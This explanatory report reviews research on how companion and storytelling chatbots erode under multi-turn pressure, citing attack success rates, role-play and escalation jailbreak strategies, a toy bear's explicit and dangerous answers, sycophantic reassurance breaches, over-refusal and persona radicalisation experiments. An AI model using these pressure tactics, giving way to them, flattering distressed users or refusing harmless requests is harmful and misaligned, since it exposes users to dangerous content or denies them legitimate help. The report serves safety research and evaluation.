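# Protecting companion and storytelling chatbots from sustained manipulation, and why heavy protection can silence them

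## Companion and storytelling agents, persistent pressure and two ways to fail

A companion agent is a chatbot for ongoing company or emotional talk, usually with a fixed character. One example is Replika, an app that gives each user a private friend or partner. A storytelling agent narrates, plays a fictional character or performs for an audience. On character.ai, users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. The site gets more than 100 million visits a month, according to *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026). The two kinds of agent overlap, because people grow attached to fictional characters too. About half of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots of any kind, according to a Pew survey cited in the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026). The report adds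 that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support.

Some users try to make these agents voice hateful ideas or drop their limits. Sustained solicitation means repeated attempts, over many turns (a user message and the agent's reply) or sessions, to make an agent say or adopt something harmful. Companies defend against it with guardrails, which are any rules, filters, classifiers or training meant to keep an agent within limits. A persistent user can push a poorly protected agent into saying almost anything, but too much protection stops the agent from holding the conversations it exists for.

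### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is a language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The developer then trains it further on human judgments about which replies are better. This stage includes safety training, which uses examples and comparisons to make the model more likely to decline harmful requests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3.1 model on sample conversations that included safety data, then rewarded replies that a second model predicted human annotators would find engaging.

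After that, the model normally stays the same. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that talking to a user does not change it. Companions built on the same model differ because they are given different text. The persona, meaning the character an agent is instructed or trained to keep, is mostly a written description of name, age, temperament and manner of speaking. Software places this description in the context, the text a model reads before each reply. In Meta's system, the context consists of the operator's general instructions, the character's own instructions and the conversation so far. The model processes all of it again for every reply, so something the user said ten turns ago shapes the next reply because it is still in the context. This complicates safety, because users write a good part of the text that governs what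 the agent does next.

Stored memory carries some of that text from one session to another. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes Lita, a small companion chatbot that ran on Slack for about a month. Lita kept the last 20 turns as short-term memory and up to 100 facts about each user as long-term memory, along with observations of the user's habits and a "self-narrative" made up of entries about Lita itself. Each reply drew on the eight self-narrative entries with the highest confidence. The designers included the persona text when Lita generated replies but not when it updated the self-narrative, so a limit written only into the persona would not have applied to what Lita stored about itself.

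Filters check both the messages going into the model and the replies coming out. Many are classifiers, separate models that label a message, reply or conversation as acceptable or not. Meta's system automatically rejects unsafe user messages and replies before an answer goes out, and it screens characters when users create them. A refusal can therefore come from the input filter, the model's own training or persona, or the output filter, and the user often can't tell which.

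### Who presses, and why

Trolls want to get a friendly character to say something vile and share the screenshot. The standard example is Microsoft's Tay, which Twitter users had posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Users who seek forbidden content want the sexual, violent or hateful text itself, and the agent's limits are only an obstacle to getting it. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found the two easy to confuse. They examined messages that a content classifier had flagged for harassment but that contained none of the hostile phrases on their list. Only about 8 percent of these messages were aimed at the assistant, and the rest were requests for toxic material, such as racist jokes.

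Ideological recruiters try to persuade the agent to accept a doctrine, either because its agreement satisfies them or so that it will repeat the doctrine to others. A patient, courteous argument for a hateful idea may contain no insults, threats or attempts to override the agent's instructions, so a filter for those things would probably miss it.

The pressure can also come from software. Fabes and colleagues describe group chats with several companions, where an outside program keeps a shared transcript, decides who speaks next and gives each model the whole text with the speakers labelled. One agent's words therefore enter another's context just as a human's do. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to play the user in thousands of test conversations, with instructions to push the companion toward a particular kind of harm.

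People in distress may also put sustained pressure on a companion without meaning any harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. The posters described turning to companions for comfort and recognition, and some described dependence. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. Someone in that state may repeatedly ask a companion to confirm a hopeless belief and react angrily when it refuses, which looks much like an attack if one only counts messages.

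In the conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied, coercive messages (attempts to override the rules, aggressive demands, false claims of authority) were most common at the start, making up 1.14 percent of first messages and half that share of second messages. In conversations of at least twelve turns, insults and threats rose from 0.53 percent of messages at the second turn to 1.25 percent at the twelfth. The early coercion fits people who arrive with a prepared trick, and the rise in insults and threats fits people who are losing patience, though neither pattern identifies any individual user.

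### How common hostile use is

The often-repeated estimate that 10 to 50 percent of human interactions with conversational agents are "abusive" is old and broader than it sounds. Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026) repeated the figure, which Sheryl Brahnam of Missouri State University gave in Emerj's *Calling Siri Names?*, an interview about her team's study of interaction logs. Fortune (2016) dated the estimate's publication to 2015, so it predates today's chatbots.

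Brahnam defined abuse to include both language that would be unacceptable between two people and use of the agent outside its role, as when a student treats a teaching agent as something other than a teacher. Fortune mentioned the rudeness but not the off-role use, and Nautilus gave neither the definition nor the date. Because the definition includes off-role use, the upper end of the range is not very surprising and is little evidence of hostility.

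Other counts are more precisely defined, but they measure different things. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, studied chats with Jabberwacky, a prize-winning chatbot of 2005, and classed 10 percent of the word stems as abusive language. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) reports abuse, most of it sexually explicit, in about 5 percent of 600,000 customer conversations searched by keyword. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, put the share of users who behave aggressively at about 10 percent. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of chatbot conversations, 20 percent of the annotators' labels indicated abuse, and 92 percent of the abuse was directed at the system. These figures don't show a trend because they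 are percentages of different things: word stems, conversations, users and labels.

Zeng and colleagues made the most careful measurement, analysing 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. At least one of their two detectors, a list of hostile phrases and a content classifier, flagged about 5 percent of user messages. After they corrected a narrower set of flags for false alarms, mistreatment aimed at the assistant came to 0.90 percent of messages. At that rate, a service that receives a million messages a day would get about 9,000 that mistreat the assistant.

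Even this figure is uncertain. The conversations date from 2023 and come mostly from a public site where people compare and provoke models, which probably inflates it, but a small check of unflagged messages found hostility that both detectors had missed. The share of conversations containing harassment also varied thirteenfold between models, from 0.54 to 7.21 percent. Most of that difference was already present in the first message, before the model had replied, so hostile users seem to choose which models they target. Human likeness may matter too, since *What's to bullying a bot?*, a study of 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, found more verbal aggression and sexual comments where the bot seemed more human. None of these counts covers modern companion apps, which are designed to seem human.

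### Giving way and shutting down

The first way a companion agent can fail is by giving in to persistent pressure. Liao and colleagues had ten models play companions in 1,300 situations, each designed to draw out a harmful behaviour, such as hate speech or manipulation of the user. On average, the companions behaved unsafely in 9.80 percent of cases when the conversation lasted one turn and in 28.14 percent when it lasted seven.

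The second way to fail is to stop being useful. A false positive is harmless content that a guardrail treats as harmful. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. False positives often cause over-refusal, but a model can also over-refuse without any filter because its safety training was too broad. Nie and colleagues report that false refusals by Meta's characters on prompts from real users fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent across 15 versions of the model, with temporary increases on the way. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, the rate passed 30 percent in two of the early versions and was still around 20 percent at the end. They attribute such peaks partly to over-cautious safety tuning. Zo, Microsoft's successor to Tay, was an earlier and cruder case that shut down harmless talk if it touched on religion or politics.

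For a single request there are four possible outcomes.

| | The agent answers | The agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Useful reply | Over-refusal |
| **Harmful request** | The agent gives way | Correct refusal |

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a stricter filter moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows. An agent that declined everything would never give way, so a safety score based on the bottom row alone is a poor measure of whether anyone would want to talk to the agent.

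A conversation does not fit neatly into the table, however, because an agent can neither answer nor decline, and instead change the subject, make a joke or produce a stock phrase. The judge in the CompanionSafe tests counted both declining and redirecting as safe. That was reasonable for the question Liao and colleagues were asking, but a companion that changed the subject at every turn would score perfectly. Nie and colleagues looked for some of the behavior not captured by such a score, tracking templated replies and preachy ones separately from refusals.

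An agent can also pause or leave. Soft withdrawal means pausing or stepping back while leaving the conversation open. Hard disengagement means stating unconditionally that the agent will not continue, with no way back offered. Either one affects every later request, including the harmless ones, and the harm depends on the user. A troll loses some entertainment, but for the teenagers in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, interruptions of service and changes to a companion could themselves be distressing.

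Users can also repeat a harmful request until the agent grants it. If an agent refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, the user still gets what they asked for, even though nine of the ten responses were correct. A useful record of a conversation must show whether the agent ever gave way, how much harmless talk it refused, and whether the user could continue afterwards.

### Why these agents are a hard case

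Refusing in a flat, official voice does little harm to a general assistant, but it breaks the persona of a companion or character, and that persona is the product. At Meta, annotators mildly challenged characters to see whether they would keep to their instructions, and counted refusing to discuss appropriate topics as one kind of violation. The violation rate fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent between the second and eighth versions. This helps users who want a consistent character, but a character with hostile instructions will also follow them more faithfully unless another guardrail intervenes.

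A companion's warmth also causes problems. Fabes and colleagues trace the agreeableness of companions to training on human preferences, and cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2024) on five widely used assistants. In that work, human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes rated a well-written reply that confirmed the user's belief above an accurate one. Companion products build on that tendency. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* describes AI toys that hold a child's attention partly by always complying and comforting. To resist sustained solicitation, an agent must be able to keep disagreeing with someone it is supposed to please.

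Storytelling agents also play villains. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 safety test questions to characters on 16 platforms, and on average 65.1 percent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7 percent for general-purpose models. They wrote that fiction made up only of inoffensive characters "would lack depth", so they did not conclude that all unsafe content should be removed. Role-play is also a well-known way to get models past their safety training, and it is how people normally use these platforms.

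Still, the need for villains explains only part of the gap. Some of the worst results were for questions about illegal activities, which the median platform answered unsafely about 80 percent of the time. Unlike a villain's contempt, which can stay inside the story, a workable plan for a crime is just as usable in real life, whichever character gives it.

Platforms may have a commercial reason to limit safety measures. On 13 of the 16 platforms, the most popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make popular characters less appealing. The correlation doesn't establish this, since users may simply prefer the kinds of character that give unsafe answers.

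## How resistance falls over a long conversation

The companions that Liao and colleagues tested behaved unsafely almost three times as often over seven turns as over one. Part of an increase like that comes from the user having more attempts. Models choose their words with some randomness, so they can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. If a model refused correctly 95 percent of the time, and each attempt were independent, a user who asked ten times would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

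Another problem is erosion, where the chance that each reply is safe falls as the conversation goes on. A test can distinguish erosion from the effect of extra attempts if it records the share of safe replies at each turn, but not if it records only whether the agent ever gave way.

### Why a refusal at turn 1 may not last

The model is the same at turn 1 and turn 10, and only its input differs. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, write each reply as

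*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the reply at turn *t*, *f* is the model, *p* is the persona description, *h*ₜ₋₁ is every earlier message and reply, and *u*ₜ is the user's new message. At turn 1 the history is empty and the model responds to a bare request. By turn 10 the history holds nine user messages and nine replies, and the same request is a small part of a much longer text.

An agent's own earlier replies are part of the text it responds to. Language models learn to produce text that fits what comes before it, so a small concession can make a further one more likely. A companion that refused outright at turn 1 may grant a milder, partial version of the request at turn 4. The user's request at turn 5 then goes only a little further than something the companion has already written. This is a form of carryover, the tendency of a behaviour in one turn to make the same behaviour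 more likely in the next. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, propose carryover as one reason refusals become less consistent, though their experiments did not isolate it.

By this stage the user's messages may look innocent. Only the earlier messages show what a request for more detail is about, so a filter that reads one message at a time will probably let it through. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to address this problem by recognising risk that emerges through subtle or changing cues.

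Human ratings also contribute, because they teach models to be agreeable, and giving in to a user who objects to a refusal is a way of agreeing. Salmani and Lewis add that most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful request. A model trained this way gets far more practice at refusing in an opening exchange than at refusing for the thirtieth time. In an August 2025 statement quoted in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade."

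Instructions at the start of the context may also lose influence as the conversation grows. Some providers shorten long conversations by having a model summarise the older parts. In Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, questioned which facts such a summary keeps. The summary might keep how the user likes the agent to behave but drop the reason the agent refused something.

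### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis measured how models' resistance eroded over conversations much longer than those in most safety tests. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original goal. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

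Depth here means a message's position in the conversation, counting from the opening request at depth 0. The agent's replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, they built ten complete trees for every combination of model and request. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, which produced 2,048 different paths through each tree. With a tree, the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky turn in the conversation. But the number of messages doubles at every step, which makes a tree of depth 101 impossible to compute, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 unbranched paths per combination.

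| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Salmani and Lewis also mention that safety fell from near-complete to roughly 45 percent by depth 11. That figure describes a single tree, for Llama and the medical request. The table gives a better idea of the range.

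Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply. A test of six or seven turns would therefore show most of the decline in these models, but not how low the rate eventually goes. Extra attempts alone don't explain the decline, because each rate covers only replies at a given depth, and more attempts would leave it unchanged.

The share of safe replies kept falling even though the simulated user did not become more extreme. Llama Guard rated a growing share of the user's messages safe, around half or more after depth 30 to 40. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the accumulated history matters. The user could still have been pursuing the harmful goal indirectly in messages rated safe, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly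 adversarial conversation may have influenced how the classifier scored the replies.

Tests of attacks normally stop once the attack succeeds, but these conversations continued after the first unsafe reply. If a model became unsafe at the third reply and never recovered, the conversation counts as a failure at every later depth. Some of the decline may therefore come from models that failed once and kept giving unsafe replies. For a companion chatbot, recovering after a lapse would then be as important as avoiding one.

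Two requests are far too few to establish how common this is, and all three models are small by commercial standards. The setup also combines repetition, length and the model's own earlier replies. Salmani and Lewis describe the result as a loss of safety under sustained persistence and do not attribute it to length alone.

### Commercial models under repeated attack

Larger models from the leading companies start out more resistant to manipulation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which users can reach only through the company's service. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. They sent the models 30,090 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt by rewording a refused request, breaking a task into parts, assigning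 the model a role or escalating gradually.

| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

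Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude. Anyone choosing a companion's model by single-turn scores would miss that difference. Settings can matter just as much. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

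All three Amazon models in the test did better in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance simply erodes as a conversation goes on. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks. Many of the single prompts already contained a trick, such as impersonating another AI system, and a model can be weak against those tricks but still resist well in conversation. The same difference affects the other rows, so the rise for GPT-5.4 from 2.74 to 24.68 percent doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns.

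Role-play was the most successful of the five main multi-turn strategies, at 29.89 percent across all models, while gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20.04 percent. The gap is modest, but it is a problem for storytelling agents, because role-play is their purpose.

These rates describe bare models facing deliberately difficult prompts, without the operator's instructions or filters that a finished product would have. Conley and Chang also took the success and failure labels from Cisco's own testing process without rechecking them. Their figures are most useful for comparing models and give little indication of how often a companion app built on one of them would fail.

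### When the user wants reassurance

People in distress tend to press for comfort and commitment, and models give in to that pressure as well. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 patients with problems such as panic disorder, alcohol addiction and paranoia. The patients talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 also acted as judge and ended the conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a limit written for that patient. The limits ruled out absolute promises that everything would be fine, taking on the role of a therapist or caseworker, presenting the chatbot as the patient's main support, and endorsing harmful beliefs or self-harm.

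Each patient used two approaches. On the fixed path, the patient moved from everyday worries to more loaded requests according to a plan, whatever the model replied. Under adaptive pressure, a planner examined each reply for signs of softening and directed the patient's next message there. The share of conversations that ended in a breach was nearly identical, at 87.3 percent on the fixed path and 88 percent under adaptive pressure. But the average breach came at turn 9.21 on the fixed path and turn 4.64 under adaptive pressure. (Straight Arrow News attached the 9.21 turns to the 88 percent, which mixes up the two conditions.)

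On the fixed path, the risk of a breach per turn must have increased over the conversation. A constant risk of about 10 percent per turn would also produce breaches in 87 percent of 20-turn conversations, but the average breach would come at around turn 7, earlier than it did. However, the patient's requests also became more demanding, which could explain the increase without any effect of conversation length. The adaptive results are clearer evidence of the effect of pressure. A patient who adapted to each model's weak points got a breach in half the time, from the same models and with the same background story.

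About half of all breaches were absolute reassurance, such as telling a frightened person that they will definitely be fine. Friends say this to each other constantly, so the 87 percent figure is not comparable to failure rates for weapons or hate speech. However, Cheng and colleagues argue that such reassurance harms people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because it relieves the anxiety briefly but makes the next doubt harder to tolerate. The concern is especially plausible for companion agents, because the same user can come back for reassurance every day.

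Other breaches were more obviously serious. One simulated patient was a 29-year-old man, recently sober, who distrusted the health system and wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor. Under adaptive pressure, Gemini agreed to hold him to account every night and keep it confidential, a promise a chatbot cannot keep. With patients who had delusions or paranoia, adaptive pressure led the chatbot to endorse their harmful beliefs in every case.

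The experiment depends heavily on GPT-5.2, which wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients, planned the pressure and judged the replies. Cheng and colleagues checked the logs for a random sample of 20 patients by hand. They found more breaches in Chinese than in English, so a limit that seems strong when tested in one language may be weaker in another.

### Long conversations without pressure

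Michal Luria, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Straight Arrow News that safety mechanisms tend to work less well as a conversation gets longer. The experiments described so far are consistent with that, but in all of them the user was pressuring the chatbot. Testing the effect of length alone requires a long conversation without that pressure.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. They generated harmless dialogues of more than 100 turns, longer than 99.99 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. Half were interviews about the character's childhood, work and opinions. The other half used real users' ordinary requests, such as asking for recipes or travel plans.

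They then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, starting before the first turn, and inserted the same test questions at each cut. This let them compare a model's answers to the same question with no history, after a dozen turns and after a hundred. Some questions were harmful. Others, such as how to "kill" a computer program, only sounded harmful, and a good agent should answer them.

Over the course of a dialogue, the personas' knowledge, style and personality became less distinct, and the replies came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. The effect was stronger when the user was asking for practical help, and weaker, though still present, in larger models. Even the longest dialogues fitted comfortably within the amount of text the models could process, so a lack of room does not explain the change. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation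 dilutes the persona description, and the model returns to its default behaviour.

The models refused more harmful questions as their personas faded. At the start, the personas had answered more of these questions than the plain models did, but the difference shrank as a long, harmless history moved each model in this experiment back toward its safer default. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the history was full of harmful requests and partial answers, and the later replies followed that pattern. Long chats therefore don't always erode safety, and a conversation's content seems to matter more than its length.

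Some of the increase in refusals may come from how the researchers counted them. They counted only explicit refusals, not answers that dodged the question in character. When a tester asked one model, playing Michael Scott, how to snipe a politician, it misunderstood the question, as the character would, and talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with people. Nobody could use that answer to hurt anyone. If such a model later says plainly that it can't help, the refusal rate rises, even though the earlier answer was arguably no more dangerous than the refusal.

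The test questions also came without warning and only once, so the experiment can't show whether an agent is easier or harder to wear down after a hundred friendly turns, as when a companion's regular user begins to push. The experiment also didn't test limits that appear only in the persona description. Those might well fade along with the rest of the persona, which would be a reason not to rely on them.

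Refusals of safe questions also rose in the interview dialogues, which most resemble ordinary use of a companion or character, but not in the practical dialogues. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma-3-27B at first gave atmospheric advice on staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 turns of interview, it refused to help even with a fictional massacre. Nobody had attacked it or said anything unfriendly, so a long conversation about itself can be enough to make an agent over-cautious.

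### Three AI toys

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested chatbot toys for the 2025 holiday season and found that safeguards weakened over long conversations in some but not all of them. Murray and colleagues bought four toys, but one could not stay online long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the xAI model of the same name; and a small robot called Miko 3. The researchers asked about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, then tried again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

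Early on, all three toys tended to dodge such questions or refer the child to an adult, although Kumma, a toy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually gave some information first. In the longer conversations, only Kumma stopped resisting. It described sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones that the researchers had not mentioned. This happened in one conversation after a researcher asked persistently, and in another after some talk about a children's cartoon and a single mention of the subject.

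Kumma's protection was weak from the start, so erosion explains only part of its failure. The bear also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and PIRG does not link those answers to long conversations. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said in The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that very basic prompts had been enough. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models within days of PIRG's report.

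Curio's Grok held its limits throughout. It discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher playing a Norse warrior asked about weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe without them. Excluding weapons from a Viking story is slightly odd, but a child could keep playing. Grok's success in these tests doesn't prove that it can't be worn down. Murray and colleagues cite a newspaper account in which more aggressive questioning got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives and guns.

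The comparison is informal because the researchers reported samples of what the toys said without counting failures, and the same question could get different answers at different times. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko, but Kumma had no age setting. The toys also ran on different software, so the tests can't show which part of Grok's design made it resistant.

The reason for Miko's performance is easier to guess. In its normal mode it seemed to remember nothing from one question to the next, so a persistent user had no history to build on. A separate chat mode kept information for only a few prompts. A researcher told Miko his favourite colour was blue, then immediately asked what it was, and the robot said it did not know.

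## How an agent takes on an ideology, in conversation and through memory

When a chatbot posts something hateful, people tend to say it has adopted the idea, which can mean three different things. The chatbot may have repeated words because a user told it to. It may be expressing a view for the rest of one conversation, because the earlier messages are still in its context. Or the view may have entered something that outlasts the conversation, such as a memory store, the persona text or the model itself, and will come back in later sessions or with other users.

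| What happened | Where the view is | Who meets it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition on request | In one reply | The user, and anyone who sees the post | Deleting the post |
| A view voiced for one conversation | In the context | Everyone in that conversation | Starting a new conversation |
| A view kept for later | In memory, the persona text or the model | The same user in later sessions, or all users | Restoring the stored text or the model |

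The operator can usually tell the three cases apart by asking the question again in a new conversation and from a different account, although a screenshot looks the same in all three. If the view disappears in a new conversation, it was only in the context. If it returns for the same user but not from a different account, that user's stored memory is the likely source. If it appears for everyone, the cause is something all users share.

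### Pushing a model towards extreme views

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, measured how far conversation alone can move the views an agent voices. They had two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, talk to each other. One copy, the target, played a human, and they instructed the other, the influencer, to make the target's views more extreme.

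The experiment used 3,309 targets, each modelled on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each persona description included age, work, income, religion, politics and trust in other people. One target was a slightly conservative 34-year-old part-time secretary in a large north-eastern city who said she was very happy.

Each run opened with small talk, in which the influencer looked for a belief that mattered to the target. The target then named another belief that followed naturally from it. The target also picked the opinion it cared about least from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The researchers removed this opening from the history before the main conversation began.

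The influencer pushed the belief that already mattered to the target in the resonance condition, and the trivial opinion in the persuasion condition. Each condition had its own control, in which the influencer discussed the same belief in a neutral tone. The conversations ran for 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers gave the target a questionnaire, which they kept out of the conversation history so that it would not affect later replies.

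The questionnaire produced six measures. The target rated the importance of the belief on a five-point scale. It rated its warmth towards supporters and opponents of the belief from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings measured polarisation. It stated how much money it would give to the cause each month and how many hours a week it would spend on it. It also answered, on five-point scales, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent and whether it would go to war for the belief.

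### Resonance and persuasion compared

A belief that matters to someone will score higher than a trivial one before anybody argues for it, so comparing the final scores would be unfair. Seckin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences instead, which subtracts each control first:

Δ = (*R*ᵁ − *R*ᶜ) − (*P*ᵁ − *P*ᶜ)

*R* is the average score under resonance, and *P* is the average under persuasion. *U* marks conversations in which the influencer could use any tactic, and *C* marks the controls. The researchers calculated Δ separately for each measure at each point in the conversation.

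As an invented example, suppose that targets under resonance offer 30 hours a week and their controls offer 12, while targets under persuasion offer 14 and their controls offer 4. Resonance has added 18 hours and persuasion has added 10, so Δ is 8. The raw gap between the two groups of targets is 16 hours, but half of that gap also appears between their controls.

Persuasion alone raised all six measures above the control, even though the target cared very little about the opinion at the start. The effect on support for violent protest was small. That support fell at first in both groups, and the persuaded targets moved above the control only after about ten turns. Resonance had a larger effect than persuasion on every measure, and the gap widened as the conversation continued.

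The gap was also there from the start. Seckin and colleagues attribute this to the target's stronger initial attachment to the important belief, but that doesn't quite work, because a prior attachment would also raise the control scores and cancel out. The influencer's first few messages are a more likely cause, since most measures rose steeply early on and then levelled off or fell.

The researchers also tried seven tactics with the important beliefs, including flattery, emotional support, agreement, unverified claims and criticism of opponents. All seven moved the target further than neutral talk did, but none was the most effective on every measure. Criticising opponents led the target to commit the most time and to accept violence the most. Several of these tactics look like ordinary friendliness, so a filter for hostile messages would probably miss them.

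### What the experiment can support

An agreeable model might answer any question with a higher number after an enthusiastic conversation. To check for this, Seckin and colleagues also asked the targets in the resonance condition about the related belief and the trivial one. Answers about the related belief rose along with those about the important one, while answers about the trivial one stayed low and fairly stable. They call the rise in the related belief spillover and take it as a sign that the model's beliefs are connected.

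This rules out a general rise in all the answers. It is weaker evidence for a connected set of beliefs, because the comparison favours that result. The target had itself derived the related belief from the important one, and some pairs are close to paraphrases, such as "Satisfying jobs make a big difference to overall well-being" and a statement that meaningful work is essential for happiness. The target had picked the trivial opinion because it was the least important to it. Either way, operators face the risk that a user who makes an agent more extreme on one subject will also shift its answers on related subjects that nobody has mentioned.

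The influencer's instructions also make the results harder to interpret. They gave it fixed positions, including complete warmth towards supporters and none towards opponents, 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. The control influencer's positions were equal warmth towards both sides, no hours and no money. These positions were meant to keep the influencer's stance from drifting, but they also gave it ready-made answers to three of the six measures. If the influencer mentioned those answers, the target could have raised its own numbers by imitation. The instructions contained no position on violent protest or war, so the increases on those measures are harder to explain as imitation.

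Safety training rarely interfered. The researchers counted answers in which the target explained that it was an AI and so had no feelings, time or money. In the resonance condition, the share of these answers was close to zero in the early turns and rose after the tenth, reaching 6 to 8 percent by the end. The researchers suggest that the views may have become extreme enough to trigger the model's guardrails. Personas also fade in long conversations, which would produce the same kind of answer. Removing these answers did not change the overall pattern.

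Rephrasing the question about war also changed the results, apparently because the different wording prompted more of these out-of-character answers. So the sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction.

The study's title claims more than the experiment can show. The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the researchers got similar results when they repeated it on Qwen3-8B, which is no larger. Many of the beliefs were harmless. One was that retirement improves quality of life, and a target that offers to go to war over that belief has not taken on an ideology in the usual sense. Safety training targets racial hatred far more directly than it targets support for retirement, so the same pressure might well move a model less if the belief were hateful, but the study can't settle this.

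The target was also told to play a person and chat like one, so its answers may be a prediction of how someone would talk after half an hour of encouragement from a zealot. This would be a serious objection for a general assistant, but it matters less for companion and storytelling agents, because they also play people with stated values, and their users hear whatever the character says. A character written to prize loyalty or tradition gives a patient recruiter values to appeal to, and resonance had the larger effect in both models.

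The effect may also have been brief. The researchers did not challenge the targets afterwards, which they suggest as future work, or question them in a new conversation. The targets had no memory store and the models themselves were unchanged, so a new conversation would have begun from the original persona.

### Tay

A view lasts only if the system stores it somewhere. Microsoft's Tay is the best-known chatbot meant to learn from the public, though how much it learned is less clear than people often assume.

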